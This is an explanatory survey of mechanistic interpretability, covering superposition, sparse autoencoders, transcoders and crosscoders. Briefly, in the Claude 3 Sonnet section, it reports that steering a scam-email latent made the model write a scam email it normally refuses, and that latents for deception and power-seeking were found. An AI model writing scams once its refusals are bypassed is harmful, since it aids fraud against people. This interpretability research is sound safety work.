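# Taking language models apart into components and describing the components automatically

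## What is inside a language model, and why its parts are hard to name

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each entry in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. It does this entirely through arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Anyone who can run the model can record these numbers at every layer and for every word. But as Munigety notes in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), nobody can in general read these intermediate states the way one reads sentences.

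Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out what a model computes from its weights (the numbers set in training, which the model multiplies its inputs by) and the numbers it produces as it runs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can follow. Researchers usually try to split the model into parts small enough to understand, then describe in words what each part does. Both steps have proved harder than they sound, partly because of how the models are built.

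### One token's path through the model

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a design that passes text through a stack of layers as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). For example, the last token of the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" is "cabinet". The model first looks up a vector for this token in a table called the embedding. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often use in experiments, has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. In large models the stream can hold tens of thousands of numbers.

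Each layer makes two additions to the stream, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network, the MLP. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update as

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where rᵢ is the stream after layer i, aᵢ is the output of attention and mᵢ is the output of the MLP.

Only the attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel. For the token "cabinet", a head computes a set of proportions over that token and the ones before it. It multiplies each of their streams by a matrix and mixes the results in those proportions. It then multiplies the mixture by another matrix and adds the result to the stream of "cabinet". The verb has to agree with "keys", so for the model to continue with "are", one or more heads must move the information that "keys" is plural to the stream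 of "cabinet".

The MLP then processes only the stream of "cabinet". After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get a score (a logit) for every entry in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "are" scores higher than "is".

A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are a hundred upstream neurons for every dimension, all adding to the same vector.

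### What one neuron computes

In the original transformer, an MLP neuron was simple. It took the dot product of its input with one weight vector, set the result to zero if it was negative (an operation called ReLU), and added an output vector scaled by whatever remained. Most recent models use a gated version, SwiGLU, from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. Each neuron now has three weight vectors, which come from three matrices that *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the gate, up and down projections. With x for the residual stream after a rescaling step, the neuron computes

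activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

and adds activation × out to the stream, where "out" is the neuron's own vector from the down projection and never changes from one input to the next. SiLU(z), which Shazeer's paper calls Swish, is z times a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z. For large positive z it is close to z itself, and for large negative z it is close to zero.

If gate · x is 2 and up · x is 3, then SiLU(2) is about 1.76 and the activation is about 5.3. If up · x is −3 instead, the activation is −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. If gate · x is −2 and up · x is 3, the activation is only about −0.7, because SiLU is slightly below zero for negative inputs. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress these sign changes, which people tend to miss when they think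 of the neuron as a ReLU. In their hypothetical example, a neuron's gate vector detects that a verb should come next, and its up and output vectors both stand for the word "review". When the context calls for a verb, the neuron pushes "review" further up if the stream already points toward it and further down if the stream points away from it, so a label such as "fires on review" would cover only half of the neuron's behavior.

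It is unclear why the gate helps. In Shazeer's tests, SwiGLU lowered the log-perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, from 1.677 to 1.636 with the same number of parameters and amount of computation, but he offered no explanation.

Neurons are nonetheless the obvious first candidates for the parts of a model, because an MLP's non-linear step acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons' activations would therefore change the model's behavior, even if the surrounding matrices were rotated to match. The residual stream can be rotated along with every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behavior, so the 768 individual numbers in GPT-2 small's stream have no special standing. Researchers say that the residual stream, unlike an MLP's neurons, has no privileged basis.

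### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

If each neuron represented one feature, meaning one property of the input or of the model's state, we could describe a model by cataloguing its neurons. For a while, this seemed possible in image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, and found neurons for curves at particular angles and for dog heads in any pose. They gave seven kinds of evidence that the curve neurons detect curves, including a set of hand-written weights that largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour.

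Olah and colleagues also found neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When they generated images to excite the neuron as strongly as possible, they got recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it responds to each of these separately rather than to some subtle property they share. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make a network harder to understand than their number alone would suggest. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine one at a time.

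Neurons in language models often seem to respond to several different patterns, a property called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Geva and colleagues (2020) found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model, as cited in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. In January 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues) still treated "widespread polysemanticity" as the basic obstacle to interpreting neurons.

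### Superposition

One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, a neuron that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues reasoned that this saves the network a neuron, and that later layers can still tell cars from dogs because the two seldom appear in the same place.

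Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, developed this into a mathematical hypothesis. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model uses these directions to store more features than it has dimensions, giving each feature its own direction. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the others look slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, the benefit of storing more of them may outweigh the interference. Neurons would then be polysemantic, because there would be more features than neurons.

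A small example has three features in a plane, represented by three vectors of length 1, each 120 degrees from the next. The dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5. The stored vector is the sum of the active features' vectors. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's vector, then applying a ReLU.

| Features active at strength 1 | Raw readings for 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
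|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference completely, so two dimensions can represent three features without error. When two are active, both readings are half their true value. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and all three values are lost.

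Whether the triangle is better than giving two features an axis each and dropping the third depends on how often features are active together. Dropping the third feature gives a squared error of 1 whenever it is active. Suppose each feature is active one time in ten, independently of the others. The triangle's expected squared error is then about 0.017, against 0.1 for dropping a feature. If each is active half the time, the triangle's error is about 0.56, against 0.5. The triangle's advantage also depends on the ReLU. Without it, the readings of −0.5 for inactive features count as errors, and over the three single-feature cases they add up to 1.5, against 1 for dropping a feature. Shortening the vectors reduces the 1.5 to 1 but no lower, so a purely linear network gains nothing from superposition.

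Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data of this kind. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data represented the two most important features and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. This is the squared length of the feature's vector divided by the sum of the squared projections of all the vectors, including its own, onto its direction. For three vectors in a triangle, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the measured fractions clustered at values such as 2/3 and 1/2, which correspond to triangles and opposite pairs.

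Superposition does happen in neural networks, at least in tiny ones trained on made-up data, but it is unclear how far it explains polysemantic neurons in real language models. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four features, of which exactly one is present at a time, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the model predicts the next token with certainty in that case and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the four features, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours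 the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues had hoped that training models without superposition would produce clean neurons, but the neurons stayed mixed.

Superposition remains the leading explanation. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) base their account of the field on it in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. However, some people who defend neurons as the components to study think researchers drew the wrong lesson from superposition.

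### Choosing the parts and describing them

Naming a model's parts involves two connected problems. The first is decomposition, which means choosing the components to split the model into. Shafran, Geiger and Geva, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, call finding "the right units of analysis" a central goal of the field. The second is description, which means writing a short text, or label, that correctly describes what a component does. One can test a decomposition without describing the components, for instance by checking whether they add back up to the original activation, or whether switching some of them off changes the model's output as expected. Testing a label requires a different method, for instance checking whether someone who has read only the label can predict when the component will be active.

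When a description fits a component badly, it can be hard to tell whether the description or the component is at fault. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, 307,200 of them by the count in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the explanations tracked real behaviour closely, with a correlation of at least 0.8, for just over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300. GPT-4 may have written poor labels. The survey also puts part of the blame on the neurons, which is reasonable, because no short phrase is right for a neuron like 4e:55 and even a perfect labeller would have failed on it.

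Language models have too many components for people to label by hand, so researchers had machines write the labels. A determined group can work through the 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1 by hand, and Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours on it. Labelling GPT-2's neurons at five minutes each would take one person about 13 working years. Learned components are far more numerous than neurons. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted roughly 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet, according to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026). Labelling those at the same pace would take about 1,400 working years, and the next model would need a new set of labels.

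Researchers have given four answers to the question of what the components should be. Many train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each activation from a few active units in a very large set, and treat those units as the components. Others argue that the model's own neurons are adequate components, and Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred of them were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. A third group splits up the weights, because the weights turn one activation into the next. A fourth group trains language models to translate a whole activation into ordinary text, without dividing it into components.

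## First view: the parts are sparse features learned by a second network

The case for training a second network begins with superposition. If features share dimensions, single neurons and single numbers in the residual stream are mixtures, and the features have to be separated before anyone can study them. Bricken and colleagues treat this as a problem of finding the right sum. They write an activation x as

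x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction that stands for one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in this particular activation. Researchers call the list of directions a dictionary. It has more entries than the activation has numbers, but for any one token nearly all the strengths should be zero.

Infinitely many sums fit any activation, because there are more unknown strengths than numbers to work them out from. For example, the three vectors at 120 degrees to one another from the previous section add up to zero. An activation of strength 0.8 along the first vector can therefore also be written as 1.0 of the first plus 0.2 of each of the others, or as 1.8 of the first plus 1 of each of the others. Only one of the sums uses a single vector, and it is the one to choose if we expect few features to be active at once.

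Finding the sparsest sum exactly is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Bricken and colleagues saw this as a reason to use a weaker method. They argued that the language model cannot be solving an NP-hard problem each time it uses its features, so a very powerful algorithm might recover features that the model has no access to. They preferred a network about as powerful as one of the model's MLP layers.

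They also said a dictionary would be useful if people could describe when each feature is active, if the feature's effects on later computation matched that description, and if the features together accounted for much of what the layer does. Sparse autoencoders have done fairly well on the first two criteria, at least for the features researchers chose to examine closely, but much worse on the third.

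### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer, whose units are called latents. To train one, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a given layer. The language model's weights stay fixed.

The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent values z:

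z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

Each latent has its own row in the matrix W_enc, which is the direction it reads. It takes the dot product of that direction with the activation and adds a bias before the ReLU. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each latent also has its own column in W_dec, which is the direction it writes. The decoder scales each column by the latent's value and adds them up. Training adjusts both matrices and the biases to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

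‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, known as the L1 penalty, is the total value of the latents multiplied by λ. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a higher λ gives fewer active latents, which are easier to interpret, but a worse reconstruction.

Suppose an SAE for the plane has learned the three vectors as both its encoder and decoder directions, with all biases at zero. For an activation of 0.8 along the first vector, the latents are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4 before the ReLU. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, and the decoder reconstructs the activation exactly from the one active latent. Latent values of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2 would reconstruct it equally well, but with λ = 0.2 their sparsity penalty would be 0.28, compared with 0.16 for the single latent. Features that are active together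 still interfere, as in the previous section's table.

This loss has a loophole. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every writing direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) closes the loophole by multiplying each latent's value in the penalty by the length of its writing direction. Other teams keep all the writing directions at length 1.

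This procedure trains the SAE without information about what the features are or how the language model later uses the activation. So if changing a latent changes the model's output in the way its description suggests, that is real evidence for the description, because the SAE wasn't trained to produce that effect.

### Shrinkage, and the variants that followed

The L1 penalty has a side effect even when the SAE has found exactly the right direction. In the plane, let a be the value of the one active latent. The loss is then

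(0.8 − a)² + 0.2a

At the true value, a = 0.8, this is 0.16. At a = 0.7 it is 0.01 + 0.14 = 0.15, the minimum, so the SAE sets a to 0.7. The penalty lowers every active latent by λ/2, here 0.1, and sets a latent to zero if its true strength is below that. Researchers call this shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues believed that it significantly harmed their SAEs, however many latents they used.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) checked for shrinkage in real SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and looked for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, these values were higher on average than the encoder's values, as expected from shrinkage.

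Researchers want a small number of active latents, a count they write as L0. Ordinary training cannot minimise L0 directly, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Researchers therefore use the L1 penalty as a substitute. Most later designs control L0 without penalising the size of the values.

Gated SAEs split the encoder in two. One part determines which latents are active, the other estimates how strong they are, and the penalty applies only to the first. TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues adapted for language models from earlier work, drop the penalty, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. The encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. This lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly instead of trying different values of λ.

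TopK gives every token k latents, though a comma probably needs fewer than a technical term. TopK SAEs also adapt to the k used in training, and their reconstructions get substantially worse if a user later allows many more latents. Gao and colleagues fixed this second problem by training on a sum of losses for different values of k.

JumpReLU SAEs let the number of active latents vary from token to token. Each latent learns its own threshold, keeping its full value above it and becoming zero below it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss as the squared error plus λ times the number of active latents. That number changes in steps as a threshold moves, so it has no useful slope, and training has to rely on an estimate of how the loss would change if a threshold moved slightly.

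The plane shows how these rules differ. The table gives the value of the first latent that minimises each loss when only the first feature is active.

| True strength | L1 penalty, 0.2 per unit of value | TopK with k = 1 | JumpReLU, 0.2 per active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

At a strength of 0.4, leaving the latent off adds 0.4² = 0.16 in error, which is less than the 0.2 penalty for turning it on. The JumpReLU loss therefore favors leaving latents off for weak features and turning them on at full strength for strong ones. TopK turns on latents for all features, including one with a strength of 0.05 that may be noise.

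It is unclear which of these designs is best. Gao and colleagues found that TopK performed better than the alternatives they tried, including an earlier threshold method, and that removing shrinkage explained only part of its advantage over the L1 penalty. McDougall and colleagues describe JumpReLU as slightly better than other approaches and also value the control it gives them. They set a target for the average number of active latents and penalised the squared distance from it. An extra penalty on latents that were active too often let them eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

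Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, called absorption. Suppose one latent stands for animals and another for dogs. Both should be active on the word "dog", but an SAE can activate one fewer latent by building the animal direction into the dog latent's writing direction and leaving the animal latent off. The animal latent then covers all animals except dogs, which is hard to guess from a list of the texts that activate it most. Any method that rewards sparsity encourages absorption.

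A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each activation several times, first from a short section at the start of its list of latents, then from longer and longer sections that start at the same place. The loss adds up the errors from all the reconstructions. The early latents must therefore reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the later ones, so they tend to learn general features and activate whenever those features are present. The design works with either TopK or JumpReLU.

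### Dead latents

Many latents in large SAEs also go unused. If a latent's reading is below zero for every activation in the data, it always outputs zero, so it contributes nothing to the reconstruction and receives no training signal that would bring it back. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that, without preventive measures, up to 90% of latents died.

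Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by periodically resetting their reading directions to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues instead initialized each latent's reading direction to match its writing direction, and added a second loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both changes, only 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead.

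### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

The results that made SAEs popular date from 2023 and 2024, and the language models studied are now several generations old. These results are still the most detailed evidence for this view.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion MLP activations from the one-layer, 512-neuron model in the previous section. They most closely examined an SAE with 4,096 latents. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When they ablated the latent (set its value to zero), the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse.

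No neuron matches the Arabic latent. The neuron whose activity correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on it, and found a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first. The Arabic latent therefore seems unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, they say they picked it partly because Arabic characters are easy to count. It is also inactive on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different latent is active. A later section discusses whether other latents recur across training runs.

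A single-layer model stores very little knowledge, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried it in May 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Dead latents made up 2%, 35% and 65% of the three SAEs, so the largest had only about 12 million working latents.

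Some of the latents respond to quite abstract concepts. One responds to mistakes in computer code, including division by zero and misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspellings in English sentences. Another responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, though the SAE was trained only on text.

Templeton and colleagues tested what these latents do by steering, which here means fixing a latent at a chosen value while the model runs. When they set the code-error latent to three times its normal maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it far below zero, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. Setting the Golden Gate latent to ten times its maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge. Steering with a latent for scam emails made the model write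 a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do.

These demonstrations use values far outside the normal range, often in texts where the latent would have been off. They show that a direction can cause a behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily uses it that way. Ablation is better evidence of ordinary use because it starts from the model's actual values. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a text in which John says he wants to be alone, and asked how John feels. The two latents whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" were those for wanting to be alone and for sadness.

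The researchers found latents related to deception and to seeking power. They were also careful about what these latents mean for safety, because a model can represent lying, for instance to understand a novel, without lying itself.

Templeton and colleagues also compared latents with neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents in the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. They also had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, write explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and use them to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were more accurate for the latents. This supports the view more strongly than the famous examples do, because nobody picked the latents by hand.

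The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the text. The team estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Latents can also represent a concept in combination. For example, one for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City. Still, the team thought the model could have orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding all of them in every layer with their methods would take more computation than training the model had.

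In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens' worth of GPT-4's activations. They also measured how the reconstruction error depends on the number of latents n and the number active at once, k. Setting k to 32 in the formula they fitted gives approximately

error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

where an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. By this formula, going from 1 million latents to 16 million lowers the error from about 0.36 to 0.30. The last term does not shrink at all as n grows. If the formula holds beyond the sizes they tested, no dictionary with 32 active latents will ever explain more than about 80% of the variance. Allowing 128 active latents lowers the floor only to about 0.18.

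Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which would be harmless, or structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture, which would be a serious problem for this view. The formula does not show which explanation is right. The team also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error.

Lower error does not necessarily mean better latents, so Gao and colleagues looked for other measures, including how many output words a single latent affects. In GPT-2 small, ablating a latent had an effect equivalent to changing 10–14% of the vocabulary scores, compared with 60% for ablating one of the raw numbers in the residual stream. They also admitted that many of the GPT-4 latents were still active on unrelated things.

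### The open suites of 2025 and 2026

Few people outside Anthropic and OpenAI could study the SAEs for Claude and GPT-4 in detail, because the models are closed. Most later research has used SAEs for models that anyone can download. Google DeepMind released a large set for its Gemma 2 models with *Gemma Scope* (2024), and replaced it in December 2025 with a much larger one for Gemma 3. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters in total.

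The new suite covers every layer of five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with a basic version and a chat-tuned version of each. Each layer has separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Most have about 16,000 or 262,000 latents, but the residual-stream SAEs at four layers have up to 1 million. All use JumpReLU with a version of the Matryoshka loss. For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues continued training the basic versions' SAEs on the chat models' own replies to users' questions.

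*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, May 2026) followed with 14 groups of SAEs for seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, covering the residual stream at every layer. These are TopK SAEs with between 32,000 and 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. The second loss from Gao and colleagues kept the number of dead latents negligible in almost all of them. The team excluded activations of extreme length from training, so the SAEs may describe those activations poorly. Many of them occur on the first token of a text.

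The Qwen Team presents its SAEs as tools for developers. In one case, a model answering an English question switched to Chinese partway through. The team ranked the latents by activity, found a strongly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it. The answer then stayed in English. The team also used latents to compare benchmarks, to sort toxic text from harmless text, and to reduce unwanted language-switching through further training. A later section compares these uses with simpler methods.

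Both suites have far smaller dictionaries than the largest ones of 2024, as their makers focused on covering every layer instead. Covering every layer helps researchers follow a computation through the model, but the smaller dictionaries probably leave out many rare concepts. If the relation that Templeton and colleagues found for Claude holds here too, a dictionary of 262,000 latents will lack most concepts that occur less often than about once in 262,000 tokens.

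*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the Gemma Scope 2 team has also "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though the team hopes the suite will be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues would rather people used SAEs to debug strange behaviour in real models than designed new SAEs.

### What is lost in the reconstruction

One way to test whether an SAE has captured what matters in an activation is to replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how well the model then predicts text. With a perfect reconstruction, the model would predict as well as before, but in practice it does worse. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) reports that inserting an SAE at one of the later layers raised GPT-2 small's prediction loss from 3.3 to between 3.44 and 3.57.

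The damage is hard to judge from such figures. Many papers compare the rise in loss with the rise caused by replacing the activation with zeros, and report the share of the loss that the SAE recovers. The 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scores 98.2% on this measure. But setting the whole residual stream to zero destroys the model's performance, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

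Gao and colleagues proposed a more informative comparison: estimate how much training computation would produce a model that predicts text only as well as the one with the SAE inserted. This estimate is possible because language models improve predictably with more training computation. For GPT-4 with their largest SAE, the result was 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 and belongs to a family in which each tenfold increase in training computation lowers the loss by 0.2. Replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss by 10, to 12, while inserting an SAE raises it by only 0.2, to 2.2. The SAE's increase is 2% of the increase from zeroing, so the SAE recovers 98% of the loss. But an increase of 0.2 also makes the model as poor as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Small differences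 in loss separate very different models, which the 98% figure does not show.

The 10% figure means that the part of the activation the SAE fails to rebuild contains something the model relies on. It does not mean that the SAE found a tenth of GPT-4's features, or that people understand a tenth of GPT-4. The figure is also for a single SAE at a single layer. Describing a whole computation in terms of latents would require SAEs at many layers, and their errors would probably add up.

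SAE researchers mostly accept this. Some object that the conversion is difficult because it requires a family of similar models trained with different amounts of computation, and many teams have only one model. McDougall and colleagues report the plain rise in loss and the fraction of variance left unexplained.

A more substantial reply is that reconstruction was never the goal. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything perfectly with one latent active at a time, by giving every possible activation its own latent. Such a dictionary would explain nothing. An SAE can also leave out a great deal and still be worth having, if the latents it finds are real and help with some task. I think this is right about individual latents, since the evidence for the Arabic latent or the code-error latent does not depend on how well the SAE reconstructs everything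 else. But anyone who accepts this reply has to give up the hope that the dictionary as a whole accounts for what the layer does, and that we could check that a model has no dangerous feature by looking through the list.

The remaining option is to improve the reconstruction where it affects the language model's predictions. For a few of their SAEs, McDougall and colleagues added a short final stage of training that also penalises any change in those predictions when the reconstruction is inserted. This steers the latents towards whatever affects the output, so their effects on the output are less independent evidence than the Arabic latent's were. Other researchers have adjusted the language model's own weights to work better with the SAE inserted. That also narrows the gap, but the SAE then describes the adjusted model rather than the one people use.

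## Learned features that imitate the computation: transcoders and crosscoders

Even a perfect sparse autoencoder (SAE) would describe only what a layer represents, not how the layer computed it. Suppose one SAE has a latent for Dallas just before an MLP layer, and another has a latent for Texas just after it. To find out whether the first causes the second, a researcher has to trace the signal through thousands of neurons. Each neuron applies a non-linear function, so the strength of the connection between the two latents depends on the rest of the activation.

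A transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced in 2024, gets around this by imitating the MLP layer. It has the same parts as an SAE. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, point out that the two designs differ only in their inputs and outputs. An SAE rebuilds an activation x from itself, while a transcoder takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output y:

SAE loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + sparsity penalty

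Transcoder loss: ‖y − ŷ‖² + sparsity penalty

Each transcoder latent reads from one fixed direction in the residual stream and writes to another. The strength of the direct connection from a latent in layer 5 to a latent in layer 9 is therefore a single number, the dot product of the first latent's write direction and the second's read direction. Ignoring the rescaling before each layer, if that number is 0.3 and the first latent has an activation of 2, the first latent adds 0.6 to the second's pre-activation.

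In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to map a whole model by listing these numbers. They found that many of the strongest connections join latents that are never active together, so those connections have no effect on real text. They mostly studied one text at a time instead.

### Latents that write to many layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, similar latents tend to appear in layer after layer. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces such a chain with latents that read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The output of layer 3, for example, becomes

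ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ z₁ + W₂→₃ z₂ + W₃→₃ z₃

where z₁ is the list of latent values read at layer 1, and W₁→₃ holds the directions those latents write to layer 3. Training minimises the squared errors of all the layers together, plus a penalty for each latent of

λ tanh(c × ‖d‖ × z)

Here z is the latent's value, d is all of its writing directions joined end to end into one vector, and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, any strongly active latent adds about λ to the penalty, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active latents.

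CLTs take a lot of compute. For a model with 36 layers, ordinary transcoders need 36 decoder matrices, while a CLT needs 666. Ameisen and colleagues nonetheless trained a CLT with 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and one with 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

### Crosscoders, and comparing two models

A crosscoder also shares latents between different places, but it reconstructs activations, as an SAE does. It uses one list of latents for several activations at once. For two activations, the loss is

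‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + sparsity penalty

If A and B are two layers of one model, the crosscoder needs only one latent to represent a feature that persists from one layer to the other. A crosscoder can also be used to compare two models, with A taken from one and B from the other. *SharedSAE* (2026) calls crosscoders the standard tool for comparing a model with a fine-tuned (further trained) version of itself.

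Each latent has a separate writing direction for each model, and researchers compare the lengths of these directions. If a latent's direction has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and almost 0 in the original, they count the latent as added by fine-tuning. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) warns that this test is noisy, and that many latents it assigns to one model represent concepts that both models have. Reserving some latents for each model in advance produces the same kind of error.

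Crosscoders may also make the opposite mistake and class latents as shared when they are not. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared although their writing directions in the two models were almost unrelated. The paper concludes that the method overestimates what the models have in common. That conclusion is doubtful if the two models were trained separately, because the residual stream has no privileged basis and they could store the same feature in unrelated directions. Classing a latent as new or shared is therefore provisional until someone checks which texts activate it in each model.

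### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model, which computes with latents instead of neurons but keeps the original attention layers. Errors accumulate, because small errors in early layers alter the input to later ones. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. They do not give an equivalent figure for Haiku.

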